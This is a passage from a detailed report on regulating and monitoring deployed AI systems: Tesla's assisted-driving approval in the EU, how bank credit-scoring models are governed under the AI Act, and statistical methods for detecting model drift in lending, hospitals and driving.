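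The update also seems to result more from politics than from monitoring. In September, ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that two of the system's speed functions broke existing rules. In October, Germany offered to support EU-wide approval if the margin fell to 10%, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Germany's vote is valuable because Tesla needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. RDW receives monthly reports but had not had to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

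The member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed the system needs further safety changes first. If the EU refuses the exemption, RDW must revoke the provisional approval after six months. Article 39 still allows cars built before the revocation to be sold in countries that recognised the approval. That rule makes sense for hardware but seems to leave open whether Tesla would have to switch off the software in cars already on the road.

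If the EU authorises the exemption, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology, here by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that a closed committee vote on one company's product would in effect decide policy for the whole industry.

### Who watches when the car crosses a border

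Responsibility for monitoring is less clear outside the Netherlands. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC (2026), RDW answered that if something happened in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it. That plan covers incidents, but a gradual decline may not produce an incident that anyone recognises.

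Suppose the system performs badly on snowy Finnish roads. RDW, which receives Tesla's reports, has little experience of such roads. The Finnish authority has that experience but did not assess the system. If the monthly report gives one average for all countries, a high error rate in Finland could go unnoticed because far more kilometres are driven elsewhere. Reporting separate figures for each country would fix this with little extra work.

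ETSC also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently. It wants investigators to treat crashes involving assisted driving more like aviation incidents, because a software fault in one car is present in every car running the same version.

### Has the Commission closed the gap?

The industry is also confused about which law applies. The transport-technology partnership ERTICO lists vehicle safety components among the products for which the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect in August 2028. But those duties apply to vehicles only to the extent that the Commission writes them into vehicle rules, and no such rule seems to be public yet.

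The two clauses that require the Commission to take the AI Act into account also have a limited reach. One, in Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), covers automated vehicles but not driver assistance like Tesla's. The other, in Regulation 2018/858, applies when the Commission updates the list of technical rules that vehicles must meet, many of which UNECE writes. To require better training data for driver assistance, the Commission would probably have to persuade other governments at UNECE or add an EU rule. A revision of Regulation 171 after the vote on Tesla's system would be a good opportunity to do this.

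Vehicle law's monitoring rules are in some ways stricter than the AI Act's. Article 72 of the AI Act requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system, but not to send regular reports to an authority. Regulation 171 requires a report at least once a year, and RDW has asked Tesla for one every month. An authority that receives regular figures can notice a decline that the manufacturer has missed or chosen not to report. However, RDW chose monthly reports for one product and only for the time being.

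Vehicle law is weaker than the AI Act on what the manufacturer has to check for. Article 72 of the AI Act requires checks against all of Articles 8 to 15, including the rules on training data. If the new perception network had learned from very few images of people in wheelchairs, the manufacturer would have to examine whether its data represented them. Under vehicle law, it has a general duty to make the system safe, and the problem might come to light only after a collision. The reporting duties also depend on the type of system. Automatic emergency braking may use a similar network, but UN Regulation No 152, which covers it, sets tests for approval and does not require yearly reports on use.

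Vehicle law regulates AI less closely when it is not a safety component. Regulation 156 covers updates to a voice assistant, so the manufacturer has to deliver them securely and check that they do not interfere with the car's safe operation. The regulation does not require the assistant to give accurate answers, and neither do the AI Act's transparency rules, which apply to the assistant directly.

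Some software in a car can be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the exemption for vehicles covers only systems that are high-risk as products or safety components under Article 6(1). A camera system that infers whether the driver is angry, for example, counts as emotion recognition, which is high-risk under Annex III. All these duties, including those on training data and monitoring, will therefore apply to it from December 2027. A camera system that detects drowsiness does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. If it is a safety component, it falls under vehicle law, like the software that steers the car.

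## Banks and credit scoring: AI duties met through existing governance

A bank generally does not need permission to start using a new credit-scoring model for lending. Supervisors rely mostly on the bank's own model risk management, and the bank can meet some of its AI Act duties through the same governance. This avoids duplicate work, but banks designed their controls mainly to prevent their own losses, while the AI Act is meant to protect loan applicants.

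### How a bank controls its models

For a credit-scoring model, model risk management consists of five main tasks:

- The bank keeps an inventory of its models, which records what each one is for and who is responsible for it.
- People who did not build the model validate it, normally before its first use. They look for weak assumptions, unsuitable data and plain errors.
- In outcomes analysis, the bank compares predictions with results. If the model expected 3% of last year's borrowers to default and 5% did, it probably needs correcting.
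- Between validations, the bank monitors the model for signs that conditions have changed. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares current applicants with those in the data behind the model.
- Change control determines who may alter the model, which tests a new version must pass and who approves it.

Much of this practice goes back to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued in April 2011. A central idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. Validators are unlikely to provide this if their bonuses depend on the model launching on time.

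### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but supervisors can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

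The agencies describe good monitoring practice in general terms. A bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when its products, customers, data or markets change. If large errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, it may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model, or apply an overlay, a correction to the model's output. In a recession, for example, a bank might raise every predicted default rate by a fifth until it has retrained the model.

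The guidance sets no minimum frequency for these checks and does not define which changes need a fresh validation. A bank that retrains its credit model each quarter could validate every version, or it could validate the retraining process once and then only test the results. The second option is cheaper but relies on those tests to catch anything unusual. Both seem compatible with the guidance.

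How closely a bank examines a model depends partly on the size of the portfolio it affects. That makes sense for protecting the bank, but a model for small emergency loans may affect a tiny portfolio and still determine whether thousands of people can pay their rent. American fair-lending law separately forbids discrimination, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which covered the bank's soundness and, in an appendix, legal compliance.

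SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning, including most credit models. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because both are new and changing fast. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves. If a bank replaced its scoring model with an agent that reads applicants' bank statements, the new system would be harder to predict, but the guidance would not cover it.

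The OCC said in April that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, none seems to have appeared. The federal agencies had kept agentic AI outside their guidance, but in September state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

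The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework includes credit decisions among the uses it covers and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on the technology's sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

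The OCC framework's most relevant suggestion for systems that change is that a bank may document a system's purpose and limits, and assess its risks, both before deployment and after a material change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, so these steps are optional under it.

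State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### When a change to a capital model needs approval

European banking law is much stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The requirement depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank can get permission to estimate these risks with its own models. Lower estimates reduce the capital requirement, so banks have a reason to prefer optimistic models.

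Article 143 of the Capital Requirements Regulation therefore requires a supervisor's approval for material changes to these models. Banks only have to notify the supervisor of other changes, some before they make them and some afterwards. Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 sets these thresholds:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets for credit risk fall by at least 1.5% across the banking group, or by at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get approval first |
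| Risk-weighted assets fall by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months in advance |
| Smaller effects | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

All of these thresholds apply only to reductions, so a retraining that makes the bank look riskier does not exceed any of them, no matter how many applicants the bank rejects as a result.

Some kinds of change need approval whatever their size. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to harmonise banking supervision in the EU, proposed shortening the list of such changes in its *Final report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (March 2026). The changes that would still require approval regardless of size are mainly redeveloping a model, re-estimating its risk parameters and significantly changing the definition of default. The EBA says routine maintenance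 would generally need only notification unless it exceeded the thresholds. In June, the EBA still listed these rules as not yet applicable.

The revision also covers how banks bundle several changes when they compare them with the thresholds, according to *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026), by the consultancy iason. It is unclear how the revision treats periodic retraining. Another iason summary says that ongoing data updates fall outside the test altogether. Retraining a model on the latest repayment records is a data update, but it may also re-estimate the probability of default, one of the model's main risk parameters. It probably makes sense to distinguish retraining that follows a method the supervisor has already approved from retraining that does not. A bank should settle this with its supervisor before the first retraining, because the same work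 could require approval every quarter or never.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain such models and to show that better performance justifies their complexity. That makes it harder to use a very complex model to calculate capital requirements than to use one only for lending decisions.

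In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers all their important models, including those used only for lending. Its five principles cover much the same tasks as the American guidance, but the regulator expects banks to assess themselves against the principles, fix any shortcomings and make a senior manager accountable. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI.

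### Which AI Act duties a bank can meet through banking law

The AI Act covers only some of a bank's models. According to Recital 58, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, credit scoring is high-risk because it determines access to money and housing and may lead to discrimination, but AI that calculates capital requirements should not count as high-risk.

AI whose main purpose is to detect fraud is also exempt. Anti-money-laundering systems are normally not high-risk either, unless the bank also intends them to assess creditworthiness, as William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains. Such a system may therefore become high-risk if the bank starts using its alerts to help decide who gets a loan.

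For credit scoring, *Recital 158* describes the special treatment of banks as "limited derogations" that avoid overlap. The table shows how these work in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Duty | Treatment for a bank |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Mostly counts as met if the bank follows banking law's governance rules |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26(5)) | Counts as met in the same way |
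| Technical documentation and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26(6)) | The bank keeps them with its banking records |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Still applies, but the bank may combine it with existing procedures |
| Post-market monitoring by the provider (Article 72) | Still applies, but the bank may add it to an existing system that protects people equally well |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Still applies, but only to breaches of fundamental-rights law if other EU law has equivalent reporting duties |
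| Data quality, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 10, 14 and 15) | Apply in full |

Article 17(4) of the AI Act expressly excludes risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting from the duties that banks can meet through their existing governance. A bank that builds its own credit model therefore can't assume that its ordinary model monitoring satisfies the Act. It can use the same team and reports, but it must also check whether the model still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as bias and human oversight.

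The special treatment covers the procedures for managing modifications, which Article 17(1)(a) makes part of the quality management system. The bank therefore doesn't need a separate change procedure under the AI Act, but Article 43(4) still requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the bank's existing procedure classifies changes only by their effect on losses or capital, an update that treats some applicants much worse could pass as minor, and staff might not ask whether it is a substantial modification. The bank could fix this by adding that question to its change form.

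Article 17(4) also requires banks to take account of harmonised standards under the AI Act, so the standard on quality management may affect how banks organise this work even though most of Article 17 counts as met.

Article 26(5) lets a bank that deploys a credit model meet its monitoring duty by following banking law. This is most useful when the bank buys the model from another company. The bank could argue that following banking law also covers its duty to inform the provider, but the provider needs the bank's repayment data, just as the maker of the stroke software needs the hospital's diagnoses.

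The same article requires deployers to stop using a system that may pose a risk and to report it to the authorities. Those duties probably still apply to banks, because the special rule for banks mentions only the "monitoring obligation". A bank must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the authority. If the groups affected or the risks later change, Article 27 requires the bank to update the assessment but does not explicitly require it to send the authority the new version.

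### The authority in charge

Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act for systems directly connected with a bank's financial services. That includes credit scoring, but not software the bank uses to screen job applicants. A member state may choose another authority if that authority coordinates with the financial supervisor. *Recital 158* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that financial supervisors have this role so that the AI Act and financial law are applied coherently.

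A supervisor that already knows the bank's models has an advantage because it can review a retraining once under both laws. But it may give more weight to the bank's financial health, which it has always examined, since few bank examiners have long experience testing whether a model treats women or ethnic minorities fairly.

The largest banks will often answer to two authorities. The ECB approves changes to their capital models, while a national authority enforces the AI Act. Under Article 74(7) of the Act, national authorities should tell the ECB about any findings that may matter for its supervision. The article contains no matching instruction for the ECB, even though a review of a capital model could well reveal a problem for credit applicants.

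### What the European Banking Authority found

In 2025, the EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common approach and cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

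The European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance four days after the EBA published its factsheet. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* notes that both documents favour proportionate rules without unnecessary burdens. In its March opinion on the Omnibus, the ECB (2026) similarly called a streamlined framework essential for complying with both the AI Act and banking law.

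The EBA's main finding is believable, but it does not rule out gaps in the applicant's protection and reveals little about whether banks' existing practice is good enough. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. Data management procedures are among the duties that count as met under Article 17(4). This substitution works only if the bank complies with banking law, so supervisors should examine those procedures before accepting them.

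### A credit model retrained every quarter

Suppose a bank builds its own model for consumer loans and retrains it each quarter. The AI Act's high-risk rules already apply to the model, and the bank described its retraining plan in the first conformity assessment. The plan lists the model's inputs, the tests for each new version and the largest permitted difference in error rates between men and women.

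A bank that uses a credit-scoring model only for lending puts each retraining through its own change control and validation. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only if the retraining is a substantial modification. The capital rules apply only if the bank also uses the model to calculate its capital requirement.

| Result of the retraining | AI Act | Capital rules |
|---|---|---|
| The bank uses new repayment data and the same method, and the model passes every test in the plan | No new assessment | Unclear: an ongoing data update needs no approval, but re-estimating a risk parameter does |
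| The bank adds spending data from applicants' current accounts, which the plan did not mention | Probably a new assessment | Probably approval, because this comes close to redeveloping the model |
| Risk-weighted assets for these loans fall by 16% | No new assessment for this reason alone | Approval |
| The new version wrongly refuses far more women than the plan allows | The bank must not release it without correcting the problem | No approval for this reason alone |

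Using one model for both credit decisions and capital calculations does not exempt it from the AI Act. The exemption for capital calculations is also narrower in practice than it looks, because the Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in approving credit. A bank therefore can't easily limit a model that rates individual borrowers to capital calculations alone.

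Small changes can add up under the capital rules, too. Suppose the model covers loans with risk-weighted assets of 1 billion euros. At the basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs 80 million euros of capital for them. Each retraining lowers the risk-weighted assets by 4%, which is below every threshold for approval or advance notice. After four retrainings, the risk-weighted assets are about 849 million euros, and the bank needs 12 million euros less capital. A single reduction of that size would exceed the 15% threshold and need approval. A bank may not split one change into several smaller ones, but four retrainings on different data are not obviously a single change.

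Approval can also come too late for the applicant. If a bank discovers that its credit model discriminates, Article 20 of the AI Act requires it to act immediately, but if it also uses the model to calculate capital requirements, it may have to wait months for approval to change it. The bank can comply with both rules by having employees decide on applications until the change is approved, but that is slow and expensive, and the employees may be biased as well. Supervisors could help by prioritizing changes that correct discrimination.

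### Drift that harms the applicant but not the bank

The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Capital rules similarly aim to ensure that a bank can survive its losses. Neither aim requires the bank to treat applicants fairly.

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people, half of them women, apply to a bank for loans. Before retraining, the bank's model wrongly refuses 10% of both the men and the women, or 1,000 people in total. After retraining, it counts part-time work more heavily against applicants and wrongly refuses 6% of the men (300) and 14% of the women (700). The bank still turns away 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If the loans it approves also default at the same rate as before, its profits and capital requirement may hardly change, but creditworthy women are now more than twice as likely as creditworthy men to be refused.

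Outcomes analysis would probably miss this because the bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank would have to check how the model treats different groups, as the AI Act requires. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Whether the new version breaks discrimination law would depend on whether the bank can justify the weight it gives to part-time work.

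Drift can also cause losses for the bank without any unfair treatment of one group relative to another. Suppose a recession raises the default rate on approved loans from 3% to 5% among men and women alike. On 10,000 loans of 5,000 euros each, there would be 200 additional defaults. If the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, these would cost it 600,000 euros. Ordinary monitoring should catch this fairly quickly, because the bank sees the missed payments and has a strong incentive to track them. Such drift also matters under the AI Act, because Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and borrowers who can't repay are harmed too.

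The aims partly overlap. Under the EBA's guidelines on loan origination, banks should already detect and prevent bias when they use automated models for credit decisions. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules have also let applicants ask for human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. These rules give a refused applicant some protection, but they do not require a new assessment of the model when retraining makes it less fair.

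The most practical solution is to include limits on unequal treatment in the retraining plan, alongside those on financial losses. The bank usually has the data it needs to check for unequal treatment by sex, but not by ethnic origin, which it may be reluctant to ask about. The AI Act lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and when other data would not be enough. A bank that never collects the data may retrain its model for years without knowing whether it has become less fair to ethnic minorities.

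## How drift is measured and how much data it takes

A bank can check within minutes whether this month's loan applicants resemble last year's, but it has to wait until they repay or default to find out whether its model still predicts defaults correctly. Most methods of measuring drift involve the same trade-off between getting a result quickly and measuring the model's accuracy directly.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
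|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new inputs or scores | Inputs or scores only | A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities and outcomes | Errors in different groups that cancel out |
| Error rates, such as sensitivity | Decisions and confirmed outcomes | Mistakes that nobody has confirmed |
| Share of cases that two versions decide differently | Both versions and a set of test cases | Whether the new decisions are better |

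### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts scores into bins, such as four ranges that each held a quarter of the applicants when it built the model. It then compares each bin's expected share, e, with its actual share, a, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose the four bins now hold 15%, 25%, 25% and 35% of applicants. The middle two contribute nothing because their shares have not changed. The lowest contributes (0.15 − 0.25) × ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.051, and the highest contributes about 0.034. The PSI is the sum, about 0.085.

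Banks customarily do nothing if the PSI is below 0.10, investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25. The bank in this example would do nothing, even though the top bin's share has grown by two-fifths.

In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis and criticise them for ignoring sample size. In one simulation, they repeatedly drew 50 borrowers from a population that had not changed and sorted them into ten bins. In 24% of the samples, the PSI was high enough to indicate that a new model was needed. Small samples differ from the population by chance, so even with no real change the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the sample size. Here that is 9/50, or 0.18, which is above the first threshold.

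They also object that with 500 borrowers, a moderate shift almost never pushes the PSI above 0.25. This objection is weaker, because the true PSI for that shift is only 0.10. Under the customary rule, a PSI at that level calls for an investigation, not a new model.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, and then test whether the actual shift is larger. This is a better approach, but the formula they recommend ties the tolerance to sampling error. The tolerance therefore shrinks as the portfolio grows, and a large bank could end up investigating trivial shifts. In their examples, the tolerance is about 4 percentage points per bin for 50 borrowers in five bins, but only 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins.

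### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Images need other measures of distance, but the idea is the same. A change in the inputs is sometimes a good warning of worse performance. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that an object detector trained on daytime images performed much worse at night. A monitor that compared the images would detect the darkness at once.

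However, a distance measure doesn't show whether a change is harmful or useful. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an update to the servers of an automated parking system. Three drift detectors all detected a change within about ten minutes. The update was deliberate and included performance improvements, but the alarm could not show whether the cars now parked better or worse.

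Very simple checks can be more useful than any of these statistics. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed and uses. The team compares distributions of image settings and patient characteristics, and gets an alert when a new scanner model appears. But two of the clearest faults showed up as a drop to zero in the weekly count of how often each algorithm ran. In one case, a new label for a type of scan had stopped the images from reaching the algorithm. An algorithm that doesn't run makes no errors, so its error rate would not have revealed the problem.

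### When default rates double and the PSI is zero

Suppose 10,000 borrowers are spread evenly over four score bins, with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 9%. The bank expects 400 defaults. A recession then doubles every rate, so 800 borrowers default. If new applicants are spread over the bins as before, a equals e in every bin and the PSI is zero.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. Artificial changes to the borrowers' characteristics raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.84. Changing only the outcomes moved none of the four monitors, because none of them uses outcomes. A low PSI therefore does not prove that a model still works.

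The test data covered 11 years, and ordinary changes over that time pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later periods, even when no artificial changes were added. A bank can avoid this by regularly updating its comparison population. But if it updates too often, it will miss slow drift, because each quarter looks much like the one before.

A calibration check would reveal the doubling once the outcomes are known, because about 8% of the borrowers the model rated at 4% risk would default. Banks also measure how well a model ranks borrowers, but that measure would hardly change, because the riskiest bin would still be the riskiest. For this reason, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns against relying on a single measure.

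### Drift in hospitals

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, one of the largest studies of a deployed model, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US veterans' health service uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They analysed 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among the patients with the highest scores, the share who later died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2017 and 2021. The researchers estimate that this drift produced 18,288 additional false positives.

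Most of the fall probably came from a drop in the share of all patients who died or entered hospital, from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period. The score ranks patients against each other, and the study counted the top 10% as high-risk each year, however healthy the population was. Even if the model's two error rates had stayed the same, this drop alone would have reduced the share of warnings that were correct to about 15%. It would also explain why removing the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

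Performance varies between hospitals as well as over time. The best-known example is the medical-records company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

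*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, even though each had adapted the model to its own patients. Each hospital therefore needs its own baseline for detecting drift, rather than a national average.

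### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the stroke software normally catches 90% of blocked arteries, and a hospital wants to notice if that falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed blockages it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 250

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. If 1% of scans show a blockage, the hospital needs about 25,000 patients. At 100 scans a day, that takes 250 days.

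The hospital will notice a rise in false alarms long before it notices a rise in missed findings. Detecting an increase in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15% takes about 250 clear scans, which the hospital has in less than three days.

Smaller declines take far longer to detect because the formula squares the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% requires about 1,470 blockages, or four years of scans. Declines within a subgroup are also slow to detect. If one blockage in five occurs in a patient over 80, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in that group alone takes more than three years.

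The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the original 90% exactly. If it has to estimate that figure from its own earlier patients, it needs about 540 blockages from before the suspected change and another 540 from after it.

Ten similar hospitals could together collect 250 blockages in 25 days. Pooling their data works well for detecting a faulty update that affects all of them. But if the software falls to 80% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other nine, the average is still 89%.

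### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The 250 blockages must include the ones the software missed, so somebody has to find those, which is easy if a radiologist reads every scan anyway. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of them. This works for common findings, but the sample has to be very large for rare ones. With the stroke software's figures, 1,000 scans without an alarm contain about 1.1 missed blockages if sensitivity is 90%, and 1.7 if it is 85%. Radiologists would have to read roughly 25,000 scans without an alarm to detect that difference reliably.

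Another option is to compare the product's results with those of other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested this method for software that detects bleeding in the brain. It used the other models to estimate how far doctors could trust each of the software's results on 2,919 imaging studies. The method requires neither confirmed diagnoses nor access to the product's code. However, if a new scanner causes all the models to make the same error, the comparison will not detect it.

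Banks wait longer for outcomes, 12 to 36 months in consumer credit according to Solozobov. A bank that retrains its model every quarter will replace it between four and twelve times before it knows how the first version performed. Missed payments in the first few months provide an earlier signal, but only about borrowers who get into trouble quickly.

The bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of those just below the cut-off. If it approves 200 such loans of 5,000 euros each, 15% of the borrowers default, and it loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the experiment costs 90,000 euros, less the interest from those who repay. A large bank can afford that, but lending to people who probably can't repay may harm them, so the sample should stay close to the cut-off.

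In medicine, a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If a program warns of sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with an alarm would have developed septic shock without treatment, but early antibiotics reduce that number to 15. Anyone counting false alarms from the records would then get 85, when the true figure is 60. This is less of a problem for the stroke software, because treatment does not change what the original scan showed.

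Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied whether a hospital can avoid the problem by monitoring only untreated patients. It can under certain conditions, such as when doctors' decisions depend only on information the monitor also has. But in simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone the model rated above 50% risk, few untreated high-risk patients remained to monitor. When the model got worse mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later. One remedy they mention is to withhold the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

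### Control charts

A hospital that tests fresh data every week, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. If it waits for an annual test, it may use software whose performance has declined for months. In practice, clinicians often check performance manually and sporadically, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

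Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. One kind, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running score. For the stroke software, each missed blockage could add 7 points and each correct detection subtract 1, with the score never falling below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the software misses an average of two blockages in every 20 and detects 18, so the score tends to fall by 4. At 85%, it misses an average of three and detects 17, so the score tends to rise by 4. The hospital investigates when the score reaches a set limit.

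The limit determines how often false alarms occur. If the hospital accepts one per 1,000 blockages on average, the chart takes very roughly 150 blockages to detect the fall to 85%. If the hospital accepts only one per 10,000, detection takes about twice as long. At one blockage a day, the chart would detect the fall in about five months with a false alarm every three years or so, or in about ten months with a false alarm every 27 years or so.

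Newer methods need fewer assumptions about the data. One family works like a bet that something has changed. The monitor starts with one imaginary euro and bets part of its total on each new case. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that if nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 euros is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check the total every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm. *WATCH* (2025) extends this approach to tolerate mild changes in the inputs and react to harmful ones.

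Better statistical methods can shorten the delay in detecting drift but not eliminate it. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that some standard methods are much slower than necessary and offers replacements that come close to the theoretical minimum delay. That minimum is longer for smaller changes.

Retraining also makes the charts harder to rely on. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations after a large shift. After a small shift, the chart raised an alarm less than half the time, often because the model had already recovered. The recovery is good for patients, but a regulator who looks only at the alarms would not learn that the model had been wrong for a while.

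### Driving: few crashes and many versions

Serious crashes are even rarer than blocked arteries. If a car has a failure rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a failure is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, the manufacturer therefore needs about 3/λ failure-free miles. For a rate of 7.1 failures per billion miles and a safety factor of two, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives 844 million miles.

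Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies that they had about three. The difference is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but three crashes are far too few to compare one software version with another.

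Minor crashes are more common, but dividing them by city and software version can still leave few in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities and with three software versions. Austin had 74. If those were split evenly, each version would have about 25 crashes, but chance could easily produce anything from 15 to 35, so a version with a crash rate a third higher might not stand out.

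Each software update makes it harder to gather enough data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the car used the same software version. Under that view, a company that updates its cars every month would have to restart its count of test miles each time.

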